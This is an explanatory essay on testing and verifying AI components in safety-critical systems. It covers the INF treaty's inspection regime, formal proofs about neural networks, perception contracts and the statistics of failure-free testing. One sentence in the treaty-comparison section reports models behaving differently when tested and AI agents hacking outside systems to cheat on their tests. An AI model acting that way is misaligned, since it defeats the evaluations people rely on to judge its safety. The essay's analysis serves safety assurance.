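# Trust, but verify: testing non-deterministic AI in safety-critical systems

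## The maxim and the vocabulary of verification

"Trust, but verify" is a Russian saying that US President Ronald Reagan made famous during the nuclear arms talks of the 1980s. Engineers now apply it to artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. These systems have long included flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and radiotherapy machines. More recently, developers have added components that learn from examples, such as software that steers driverless taxis, reads medical scans, or works as an agent, choosing its own steps through a task. Nobody can write down everything such a component should do, and it may behave differently on two runs of the same task. Developers therefore usually cannot prove that it is correct, so they try to show, over many situations, that it fails rarely enough.

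How rare harm must be depends on the setting. The U.S. National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that use. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. People accept more risk from an aircraft on a military mission than from the same aircraft carrying passengers. In 2022, the risk on commercial jets was so low that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident. Machine learning components are entering fields where the public is used to risks this low.

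### A saying and a treaty

The Russian saying, *doveryai, no proveryai*, rhymes. It may well be a Soviet coinage, though it sounds like old folk wisdom. Vladimir Dal's vast collection of Russian proverbs contains nothing like it, and the party newspaper *Pravda* ran a leading article on "trust and verify" in February 1938. Reagan learned it from Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russia. In her lecture *Reagan's Evolving Views on Russia and Their Relevance to Today*, Massie (2008) says she told him over lunch, shortly before the 1986 Reykjavik summit, that Russians always talk in proverbs, and taught him this one in Russian and English.

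Reagan said "trust, but verify" so often that it became a joke between him and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. According to the transcript in the Reagan Library's *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), when Reagan repeated the maxim at the White House on 8 December 1987, Gorbachev replied, "You repeat that at every meeting." Reagan answered, "I like it," and then praised the treaty's inspections.

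The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and its negotiators wrote it so that inspectors could count missiles. Article VII (Reagan Library, 1987) settles in advance what counts as a missile, which leaves two suspicious parties little to argue about. If a missile is stored as separate stages, the longest stage counts as a whole missile. A launch canister also counts as one unless its owner, who bears the burden of proof, satisfies the other side that it contains no missile.

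Each government then declared what it had at each site and updated the list every six months, and inspectors visited to check. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, describes ten-person teams with the right to visit 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones within the first 60 days, always under escort. Up to 30 more inspectors lived beside one missile plant in each country and watched its gates around the clock. In the first round, the teams recorded 7,681 listed items and checked the standard lengths, diameters, heights and weights in the declarations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history. Satellites supplemented the visits, and neither side could legally hide things from them. Over thirteen years, the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor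 states 540, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles in total.

The negotiators designed these measures knowing that a party might cheat, and according to the United States, Russia eventually did. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018), Coats said that Russia flew its 9M729 missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either flight could pass as legal, but in his account the two together produced a banned weapon. Coats dated the start of the secret work to the mid-2000s, after the inspections had expired. Russia denied any violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

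### Whether someone who verifies still trusts

A familiar complaint about the maxim is that it contradicts itself, because someone who verifies a claim does not trust it. Two American secretaries of state have more or less conceded the point. John Kerry asked for "verify and verify" when he announced a plan in 2013 to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Mike Pompeo proposed "distrust and verify" for China in 2020. They were right to drop the word "trust" if it means believing a claim without evidence.

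But trust can also mean reliance, or acting as though a claim were true and accepting the loss if it turns out false. In that sense the two governments did trust each other. In each of the first three years the treaty gave each side 20 short-notice inspections, so the Americans could make surprise visits to fewer than one in six of the Soviet sites in a given year. They were cutting up their own missiles at the same time, so they were relying on more than they had checked. Each side could use the checks to decide whether to keep relying on the other, and Article XV let either party withdraw on six months' notice. The Soviet trade-union leader Mikhail Tomsky had described democracy in the same terms in 1926: I trust you when I elect you, and after that I will be checking up on you.

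This is the sense that applies to machines. A passenger in a driverless car relies on it at crossings where nobody has tested it. A report on the website of the ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, recommends helping the people who supervise AI to build "appropriate trust", since these supervisors may have to recognise the symptoms of a failure as it develops. An operator who relies completely on the machine will miss those symptoms.

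Checking can be part of trust only if some result could reduce how much we rely on the system. If a company intends to launch its car whatever the tests show, its trust in the car doesn't depend on the testing.

### A car that must yield to pedestrians

A *specification* states what a system must and must not do, precisely enough to check its behaviour against. A company's promise that its driverless car yields to pedestrians is too vague to be one, because it doesn't make clear whether a man pushing a bicycle or a woman standing at the kerb with her phone counts as a pedestrian. A first attempt at a specification might require the car to stop before a marked crossing when a person on foot is on it or within a metre of it, and to wait until that person has left the car's side of the road. But the car cannot obey this rule if somebody steps out five metres ahead of it when it is doing 50 kilometres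 an hour, because it needs more than ten metres to stop. The company must add a clause for that case, and probably several more.

*Verification* is checking that the system meets its specification. Engineers can do it by reasoning about the design or by driving the car up to many crossings and recording what happens. (In the maxim, the word has a looser sense and covers checking any claim about the system.) *Validation* is checking whether the specification, and the car built to it, serve the real need. Our car could meet its specification perfectly and still run down someone who crosses between junctions, where there are no markings. It could also wait all afternoon for two neighbours chatting at the kerb. An engineer verifying the car would find no fault in either case. Safety engineers traditionally put both activities into one sequence, from requirements down through design and back up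 through testing, and the National Academies stress that an error costs much more when it is found late in that sequence.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a self-driving car is meant to work, such as the mapped streets of one city, below 60 kilometres an hour and without snow. A car at Level 4 of the car industry's automation scale drives itself with no human help, but only inside that domain. The *operational profile* is the list of situations the car meets in use, with the frequency of each. Two districts can lie inside the same domain and have very different profiles. For example, a car might fail to yield once in 10,000 encounters with children and once in a million with adults. Where children make up 1% of the people it encounters, it would fail about 2 times per million encounters. Near a school, where they make up 20%, it would fail about 21 times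 per million. The car is the same in both places, so a buyer can learn very little from a failure rate quoted without its profile.

Last, a test needs some way to determine whether the behaviour was correct, which testers call the *test oracle*. This is easy for some programs, such as the tax calculator that Cowan, who heads AI innovation at the bank NatWest, describes in *On the Empirical and Non-Deterministic Nature of AI Systems* (2025), because the tax rules fix the right answer. For the car, the oracle might be a program that reads distances from the log, or a person watching from the pavement. The two can disagree, for example about whether the car yielded if it went ahead after a pedestrian slowed down and waved it through. A worse problem arises if the program uses the car's own cameras to determine whether a pedestrian was present, because it will miss the same people the car missed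 and score those runs as passes.

### Three things called non-determinism

A system is *non-deterministic* when it can behave differently between runs of what the tester regards as the same situation. Engineers use the word for at least three things, which need largely different remedies.

One source of non-determinism is deliberate random sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the likely tokens. Testers can repeat a draw by recording the random-number generator's seed and reusing it.

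Another is unintended variation. With the temperature at zero, the model always picks the most likely token, but Cowan points out that its output can still change from run to run. This happens because computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of addition can affect the last digits. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server may split its sums differently depending on the chip or on how many customers' requests it is processing in one batch. If two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and every later token builds on that choice. Much of this variation is not random, and someone who knew the whole batch could often reproduce the result, but the tester knows only one request in it. According to Cowan, engineers can remove the variation, but the setup is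 complex and expensive.

"Non-deterministic" is also applied to a fixed program in a changing world. A car with the same software, random seed and chips can behave differently on two trips to the same crossing. If the pedestrian starts half a step later on the second trip and the sun is lower, the car may brake a little earlier. The pedestrian reacts to the braking, and the two runs diverge. No engineering inside the car can prevent this. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) concludes that normal testing cannot cover every decision context an autonomous system could face. Testers can only choose some situations and argue that they represent the rest.

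Whether a system always gives the same output for the same input is separate from how anyone knows that the output is right. Cowan classifies software by both, and the table uses his examples.

| | Same output for the same input | Output varies between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness known by logic | Tax calculator | Estimate of π from random points |
| Correctness known by measurement | Fraud detector trained on past transactions | Chatbot that answers customers |

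A fixed neural network belongs in the same corner of the table as the fraud detector. It is a long chain of arithmetic, so, rounding aside, it gives the same answer to the same image every time. In principle, one could verify it by trying every image, but a one-megapixel colour picture can take roughly 10 to the power of 7 million forms, so testers see almost none of them. Ordinary programs also have enormous input spaces, but an engineer can read the code and reason that one branch handles all the cases of a kind. A network contains millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted to reduce errors on examples, and the National Academies' committee finds no way to inspect those numbers for gaps. Testers also can't assume that similar images get similar answers. The committee reproduces two pictures of a school bus, an original and a copy with changes too slight for the eye to see.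 AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, labelled the original correctly but labelled the copy an ostrich.

The Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to find prime numbers, relies on random choices. A number that is not prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, and less than a one in a trillion chance of passing twenty independent rounds. No one can predict the next run's choices, but this hardly matters to the user because the failure rate is known and tiny. Society accepts many physical components on similar terms.

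The prime test is reassuring because its error bound is a theorem that holds for every number. No such theorem exists for a driverless car. Its failure rate has to be measured, which takes a great deal of driving if the rate is low, and the result holds only for the operational profile in which it was measured. The National Academies' committee compares the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, since the first rate is wrong labels per photograph and the second is dangerous failures per hour, and a car sees a pedestrian in many frames. Still, the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

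### Where the treaty comparison holds

Much of the INF arrangement has a counterpart in AI. Like each superpower, a developer knows more about its product than any regulator does and gains from a favourable verdict. Inspectors can look at only a sample. A system can also pass each test separately and still be dangerous in a combination that no test covered, which is roughly what Coats described with the 9M729. Unlike missiles, AI systems can themselves evade testing, and this has become a practical concern. Some models behave differently when tested, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (2026), which calls for independent oversight, cites AI agents that hacked outside systems to cheat on their tests.

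The comparison is weaker on permanence. A missile stays destroyed after inspectors watch it burn, but a developer can update a car's software overnight, and the streets around the car also change.

The comparison with arms control breaks down because there is often no complete text to check a learned system against. Treaty inspectors in a dispute about a canister could consult Article VII. In *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI, Rushby argues that assurance needs requirements and a visible design, while machine learning has neither, only training data. He considers applying the maxim to that data. Cowan goes further and treats the data as "both the specification and the evidence of correctness". In treaty terms, the list of declared missiles would also be the definition of a missile. Engineers can still specify some rules, such as a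 speed limit or a minimum gap to any object the car has detected, and check precisely whether the car follows them. But a rule about yielding to pedestrians depends on what counts as a pedestrian, and the network has only labelled examples to define that.

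## Mathematical proof and its dependence on a specification

A proof about a neural network shows that for every input in one stated set, the output lies in another stated set. It can cover infinitely many inputs, including some that nobody has imagined, whereas a road test covers only those that came up on the road. But somebody must first define both sets mathematically. Engineers can do this for speeds and distances but not for pedestrians, which limits proof at least as much as computing power does.

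### Bounding two neurons

Suppose a tiny network helps keep a car in its lane. Its one input, x, is the car's distance from the centre of the lane in metres, negative on the left and positive on the right. Its output is the strength of the steering correction. Two neurons connect the input to the output. Both are rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type that passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. The first neuron computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 while x is between −1 and 1.

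The simplest method calculates a range of possible values at each step of the network. Each neuron's value must lie between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because it allows both neurons to equal 1 at once. That cannot happen, since one equals 1 only when x = 1 and the other only when x = −1.

Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bound. If x is zero or more, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, and the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds. Each case is easy to check because the network is linear within it. But every neuron can be on or off, so a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

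Better bounds reduce the need to split. Instead of the single number used in the simpler method, a tool can use a straight line as the upper bound on each neuron's value. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. When we add the two lines, x cancels, so the sum of the two neurons is at most 1, and no splitting is needed. The leading tools use this method and split only where the lines don't settle the answer.

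No verification method is likely to be fast on every neural network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was always fast would therefore lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The same paper introduced the field's standard example, ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds)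 and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for the networks because a fault could lie between the simulated points.

The program Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds. Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, and at first lets neurons take values that no ReLU could produce. It then repairs these values one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

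Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties. One rule was that the networks must never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved two versions of it on 42 networks each, one in about eight hours and the other in three and a half. A rule about distant, slower intruders took about 110 hours on 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. It also found an input for which one network contradicted the original table. Earlier simulations had already suggested this fault, and the team planned to retrain the network.

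One of the ten properties mistakenly required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, and the team then decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The specification had failed validation, although the verification had worked. This happened even in a system with five inputs, all physical quantities, and a table of intended answers for comparison.

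The proofs also cover less than the phrase "collision avoidance" suggests. They concern the advice, and Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows it avoids the collision. Reluplex also rounded its own arithmetic to save time, so they could not strictly guarantee its answers. (Some philosophers go further and hold that a proof is only ever about a mathematical model, never about a physical machine.)

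### What the tools can settle in 2026

Research groups have compared their tools in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the following summer the main track had 24 sets. These contained 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent, and it received no penalties for wrong answers in the main track.

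Three tools settled all 186 problems about ACAS Xu, most of them within seconds. The winner's results on other sets were more mixed:

| Problem set | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a photo classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects seen by a camera that moves very slightly | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
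| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers, deliberately hard problems | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The VGG-16 result shows that a network's size alone does not prevent a proof. The size of the input set that the proof must cover also matters, and for images these sets are very small. In the indoor problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. In the transformer problems, each colour value may change by 1/255 of its range. The designers had removed the images that a simple method could settle, so the tools would probably do better on a random sample. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties, and the winner found counterexamples to most of them.

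For most of the image classifiers, the property is *local robustness*, which means that the label stays the same under every small change to one particular picture. The label can still be wrong, so a network that consistently labels a child as a bollard could pass. The two transformers in the competition label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Verification tools also need to be checked. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. It may be that good on transformers, but it received ten penalties on other sets for wrong or unsupported answers. The transformer set was unlikely to expose a false proof, because its designers had removed most of the images with a known counterexample. Ladner and colleagues also penalised 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require each tool to write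 out its proofs so that a separate program can check them. Even then, rounding will leave some borderline cases in doubt, since a counterexample that works with one piece of software can fail with another.

### Proofs that assume a good enough camera

Network verifiers cannot handle the complete vision system of an aircraft. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, call the vision software in their own landing system "well beyond the capabilities" of these tools. Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois, a co-author, leads a group that treats the vision system as a black box and proves properties of the rest of the vehicle.

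Suppose the car's steering software is ordinary code that, in each step, moves the car back towards the centre of its lane by half the offset the camera reports, and that the camera is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres. A car that is 0.9 metres off centre then ends the step at most 0.6 metres off, which is half of 0.9 plus half of the largest error. So a car that starts within 0.9 metres of the centre always stays within 0.9 metres, whatever the sequence of errors. The proof assumes nothing about the network except that limit on the error. But if the camera detects a seam of tar as the lane marking and is wrong by two metres, the proof no longer applies.

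Mitra's group calls the assumed bound a *perception contract*. It assigns to each true position of the vehicle a set of permitted readings, which can be wider where the camera is less accurate. Two conditions together imply that the real vehicle is safe. The real readings must always fall within the permitted sets (conformance), and the vehicle must stay safe whichever permitted readings it receives (correctness). Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who always keeps the reading 5 below the limit will never speed.

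The group began with lane keeping. Li and colleagues extended the method to an aircraft's approach from 2,300 metres out, and to a drone flying through a series of gates in a simulator. If a contract is too loose to prove safety, their algorithm narrows the range of conditions, such as the angle of the light, and tries again. It stops when it finds a proof or a condition in which the landing fails. A low sun can break the guarantee. The result is an operational design domain with an argument for its boundaries.

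Correctness is a matter of mathematics, but the group has to check conformance by sampling. If a share p̂ of n sampled readings meets the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For example, if all of about 23,000 readings conform, we can be 99% confident that at least 99% of all readings do. That still allows one reading in a hundred to break the contract, and a camera may take dozens of images a second. One bad reading need not cause a crash, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after it. The formula also assumes that the samples come from the same mix of conditions as real flights, and that the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn. Li and colleagues fit the contract to the same samples that they then count, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Counting a fresh set of samples would fix this.

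An advantage of sampling is that it can catch errors from any source. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), where a real quadcopter landed on a marked pad, the main source of error was that the camera and the motion-tracking system were not synchronised. Someone examining only the vision software would have missed this.

Mitra told Quanta Magazine that the vehicle is safe if the network's errors stay within the bounds, and that his team can offer a "statistical guarantee" that they do. As of January 2024, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method by landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aeroplane. Boeing's Dragos Margineantu named two tasks in landing, lining up with the runway and making sure that nothing is on it. The contract in Li and colleagues' paper deals with the first. A contract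 can limit an alignment error because the error is a number of metres or degrees, but failing to see a truck on the runway can't be measured that way.

### Writing down "pedestrian"

To prove that a network always detects pedestrians, we would have to specify which images contain a pedestrian. The images are grids of millions of numbers, and no known formula identifies the grids that show a person, who may be carrying a ladder, sitting in a wheelchair or standing half behind a van. If we had such a formula, we could use it in the car instead of the network. "Drive carefully" is no easier to specify, because a careful speed past a parked van depends on how likely a child is to run out from behind it, and a formal rule would need a number for that likelihood.

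Researchers therefore prove properties over substitute sets of images. Local robustness replaces "all images of a pedestrian" with images very close to one labelled photograph. A more ambitious approach, which a Stony Brook group contributed to the competition, uses a second network to generate the images. This generator takes a distance and some random numbers, and produces a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. The tool must prove that the network under test estimates the right distance for every image the generator can produce within a small range of these inputs. The winning tool proved 8 of these 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one unresolved. But the generator learned from examples, so a proof doesn't cover any vehicle that it would never produce.

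In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) find, like Rushby, that learned components mostly lack the specifications that make ordinary software reliable. They would settle for proven limits on how often the network errs, with each situation weighted by its frequency in the operational profile. But an error rate can only be defined if there are right answers. If two people label the same blurred figure differently, no network can agree with both, and training cannot remove the resulting error.

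Ordinary code is in a much better position because some useful specifications don't depend on the program's purpose. "Never read or write outside your own memory" is precise, and it applies to a spreadsheet as well as to a braking system. Engineers have proved properties of this kind for whole operating-system kernels, and the proof for one of them, seL4, took 20 person-years. A proof about code can also be limited, for example if it excludes memory errors only for inputs up to a set size. Still, such proofs can remove a whole class of failures from the software around a network. They don't show whether the network itself works, so even if a verified library loads a photograph of a street without crashing, we still don't know whether the network will detect the woman in it.

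### Two impossibility results

Two papers from 2026 aim to show that verifying AI is impossible in principle. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures the complexity of a string of bits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan combines an input, the AI's output and the safety policy into one string, x. The argument assumes a fixed proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. It also assumes that many strings comply with the policy. The theorem is that, for large enough n, the proof system can never prove a statement of the form "x complies, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

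To prove this, suppose that the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A small program could then go through the proofs, stop at the first one of this form and print its x. That program would be a short description of x, so x would not be complex.

The theorem is sound, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity. The theorem concerns proving both that a case is compliant and that its complexity exceeds that level. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the claim about complexity can't be proved, but a safety verifier doesn't need to prove it. Suppose the policy is that the car must never command a speed above 50, the input is a noisy photograph with a million pixels, and the output is 40. The input and output together may form an enormously complex string, but the verifier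 only has to compare 40 with 50. Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each output. If the conclusion were right, this would fail too, because the program that checks the proofs is itself a fixed verifier.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies on classical theorems. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, restricting attention to finite systems does not help a verifier that must cover all of them. Both theorems concern methods that must work for every system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can, in principle, check any one fixed finite system, although the search may take too long to be practical. A driverless car's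 network with frozen weights and fixed-size input images is such a system.

In the paper's second half, Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain ways a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety will survive the next change. The paper then concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This again goes too far. A car might rewrite its route planner every night but always pass the speed command through the same few lines of code, which cap it at 50. Even if the car's behaviour never stops changing, a short proof shows that every future version respects the cap. Similarly, no program can decide whether any given program will halt, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. They manage this partly by writing programs that are easy to prove things about, and designers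 of AI systems can do the same.

### Whether a provably safe car is attainable

People who think safety can be guaranteed want designers to guarantee it. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an online essay defending the idea, concedes that any proof about a physical object depends on a model of the world. We can prove that a car won't crash in a given situation if Newton's laws are right, but we can't prove the laws themselves. The essay proposes building guarantees in layers. The lowest layer is an operating-system kernel with proofs that it can't deadlock or overrun its memory. The next is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for careful driving. A car that obeys these rules won't cause a crash as long as its sensors are right and everyone else obeys the law. Engineers then estimate how often the sensors fail, as they do for other hardware. A neural network may still do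 the driving, with simple verified code (a runtime guard) blocking any command that breaks the rules.

Mitra's group has proved useful properties of vehicles under stated assumptions. The critics whom the essay answers therefore go too far when they object in general that proof is impractical once the physical world and messy human institutions are involved. Bensalem and colleagues make a similarly strong claim, that existing work "cannot actually achieve provable guarantees" for learned components. The plan's real weakness is its sensor layer. Hardware engineers make rare failures rarer by adding spare parts. If two cameras each miss a pedestrian once in a thousand encounters, and do so independently, both will miss her once in a million. But if both feed the same network, or operate in the same fog, they will often miss the same people, and the true figure could be close to one in a thousand.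 The verified code that blocks dangerous commands does not help if it relies on the same network to locate people.

The guarantee also depends on a large assumption about other people. It excludes pedestrians who jump out in front of the car away from a crossing, although drivers slow down near schools because children do that. The essay's defence is that nobody blames a careful human driver for a crash that someone else caused. That is a fair standard for liability, but under the National Academies' definition a system is safe when its risk is below what society tolerates, so injuries count regardless of who was at fault.

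Even so, the plan would make testing easier. Crashes are so rare that testers may wait a very long time to see enough of them. With a proof that accurate perception and obedience to the rules prevent the car from causing crashes, they could count perception errors instead, which are much more common. But Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says that safety-critical systems must meet failure rates of around one in 100 million hours, and that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. If testers can show only that perception stays within its bounds in all but one hour in 10,000, the proof guarantees safety only at that same rate, however rigorous its other steps are.

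## How much failure-free testing supports how strong a claim

Testers need about 30,000 hours of driving without a lapse to show that a car's perception goes outside its bounds in no more than one hour in 10,000. This figure comes from a short calculation that works for any series of independent trials, such as hours of driving, medical scans or parachute drops.

### Three divided by the number of trials

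Suppose a car fails to yield with probability p each time it meets a pedestrian, and that the outcome of one encounter has no effect on the next. The chance of one clean encounter is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, such a record would be very unlikely. Statisticians conventionally reject every value of p that would give the record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

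(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996. The upper limit on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n. After 10,000 clean runs, it is about 3 in 10,000. Those runs cannot support a claim of 1 in 10,000, because a car with that failure rate would produce the same clean record 37% of the time.

More confidence requires more tests. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate after n failure-free tests is 4.6/n, so a claim of at most one failure in a million needs 4.61 million such tests. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) quotes the same figure. At 95% confidence, one failure in n tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n.

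According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is easy to misread it as the probability that the car is safe, which nobody can work out without first deciding how probable that was before the test.

Whether millions of tests are practical depends mostly on how long each one takes. Ashmore, who works at a British defence laboratory, tested a control algorithm already in military use. Each processor core ran 320 tests a second and compared every output with an executable formal specification. At that speed, 32 cores would finish 4.61 million tests in under eight minutes. But for software that runs continuously, whose failure rate is measured per hour, the same calculation gives 4.61 million hours of testing, or more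 than 500 years. Ashmore thinks this is hardly plausible.

### One failure in a billion

Aviation makes much stronger claims. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. (A program either contains a fault or doesn't, but the inputs that trigger the fault arrive unpredictably, so failure still has a probability.) Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. With ten copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies, it is still 114 years, and one failure would give a very poor estimate of the rate. For the 3/n limit to support the claim, the ten copies would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years.

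Developers normally fix the faults they find, so a program improves during testing. A *reliability-growth model* fits a curve to this improvement and predicts the failure rate after the latest fix, without a long test of the final version. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value. Flight control software that handles ten inputs a second must fail no more than about three times in 10¹⁵ inputs, a level the curve reaches after 23 fixes.

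But testers can't fix the 23rd bug until they find it, and by then the program fails only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. A rare bug takes about as long to find as a low failure rate takes to demonstrate, so the model saves very little time. It also depends on the curve holding at failure rates nearly 300 billion times lower than any in the data.

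Another option is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote on the output. As with two cameras, this helps greatly only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify this assumption at such low failure rates.

Testing is much more practical for a system that rarely has to act. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, a failure expected after more than a million years of operating a single copy would be expected after 16 days of testing. Some shutdown systems come close to this, but a car has to act all the time.

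### 275 million miles

The benchmark for cars is far less demanding. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their rate is no higher. If nobody dies, the earlier formula gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

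A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. One death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Good cars can easily fail the test of driving the original distance without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing, since about three deaths would be typical over that distance, and a fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance.

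Most people hope driverless cars will be safer than human drivers, but showing an improvement takes much longer. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's figures in miles. The last row is the distance a fleet that really is 20% safer would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing it.

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
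| No worse than human drivers, with no such event | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

After 5 billion miles, a fleet that is 20% safer would have only a 50% chance of showing that its death rate is lower. A fleet that is 5% safer would need 215 billion miles, which would take a hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

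These figures treat the human rate as known and fixed, so they understate the testing needed. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that takes decades to pass may by then be compared with better human drivers in better cars. The rate also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark rate and lengthen the test. Crashes and injuries are frequent enough to measure, but by one estimate 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported.

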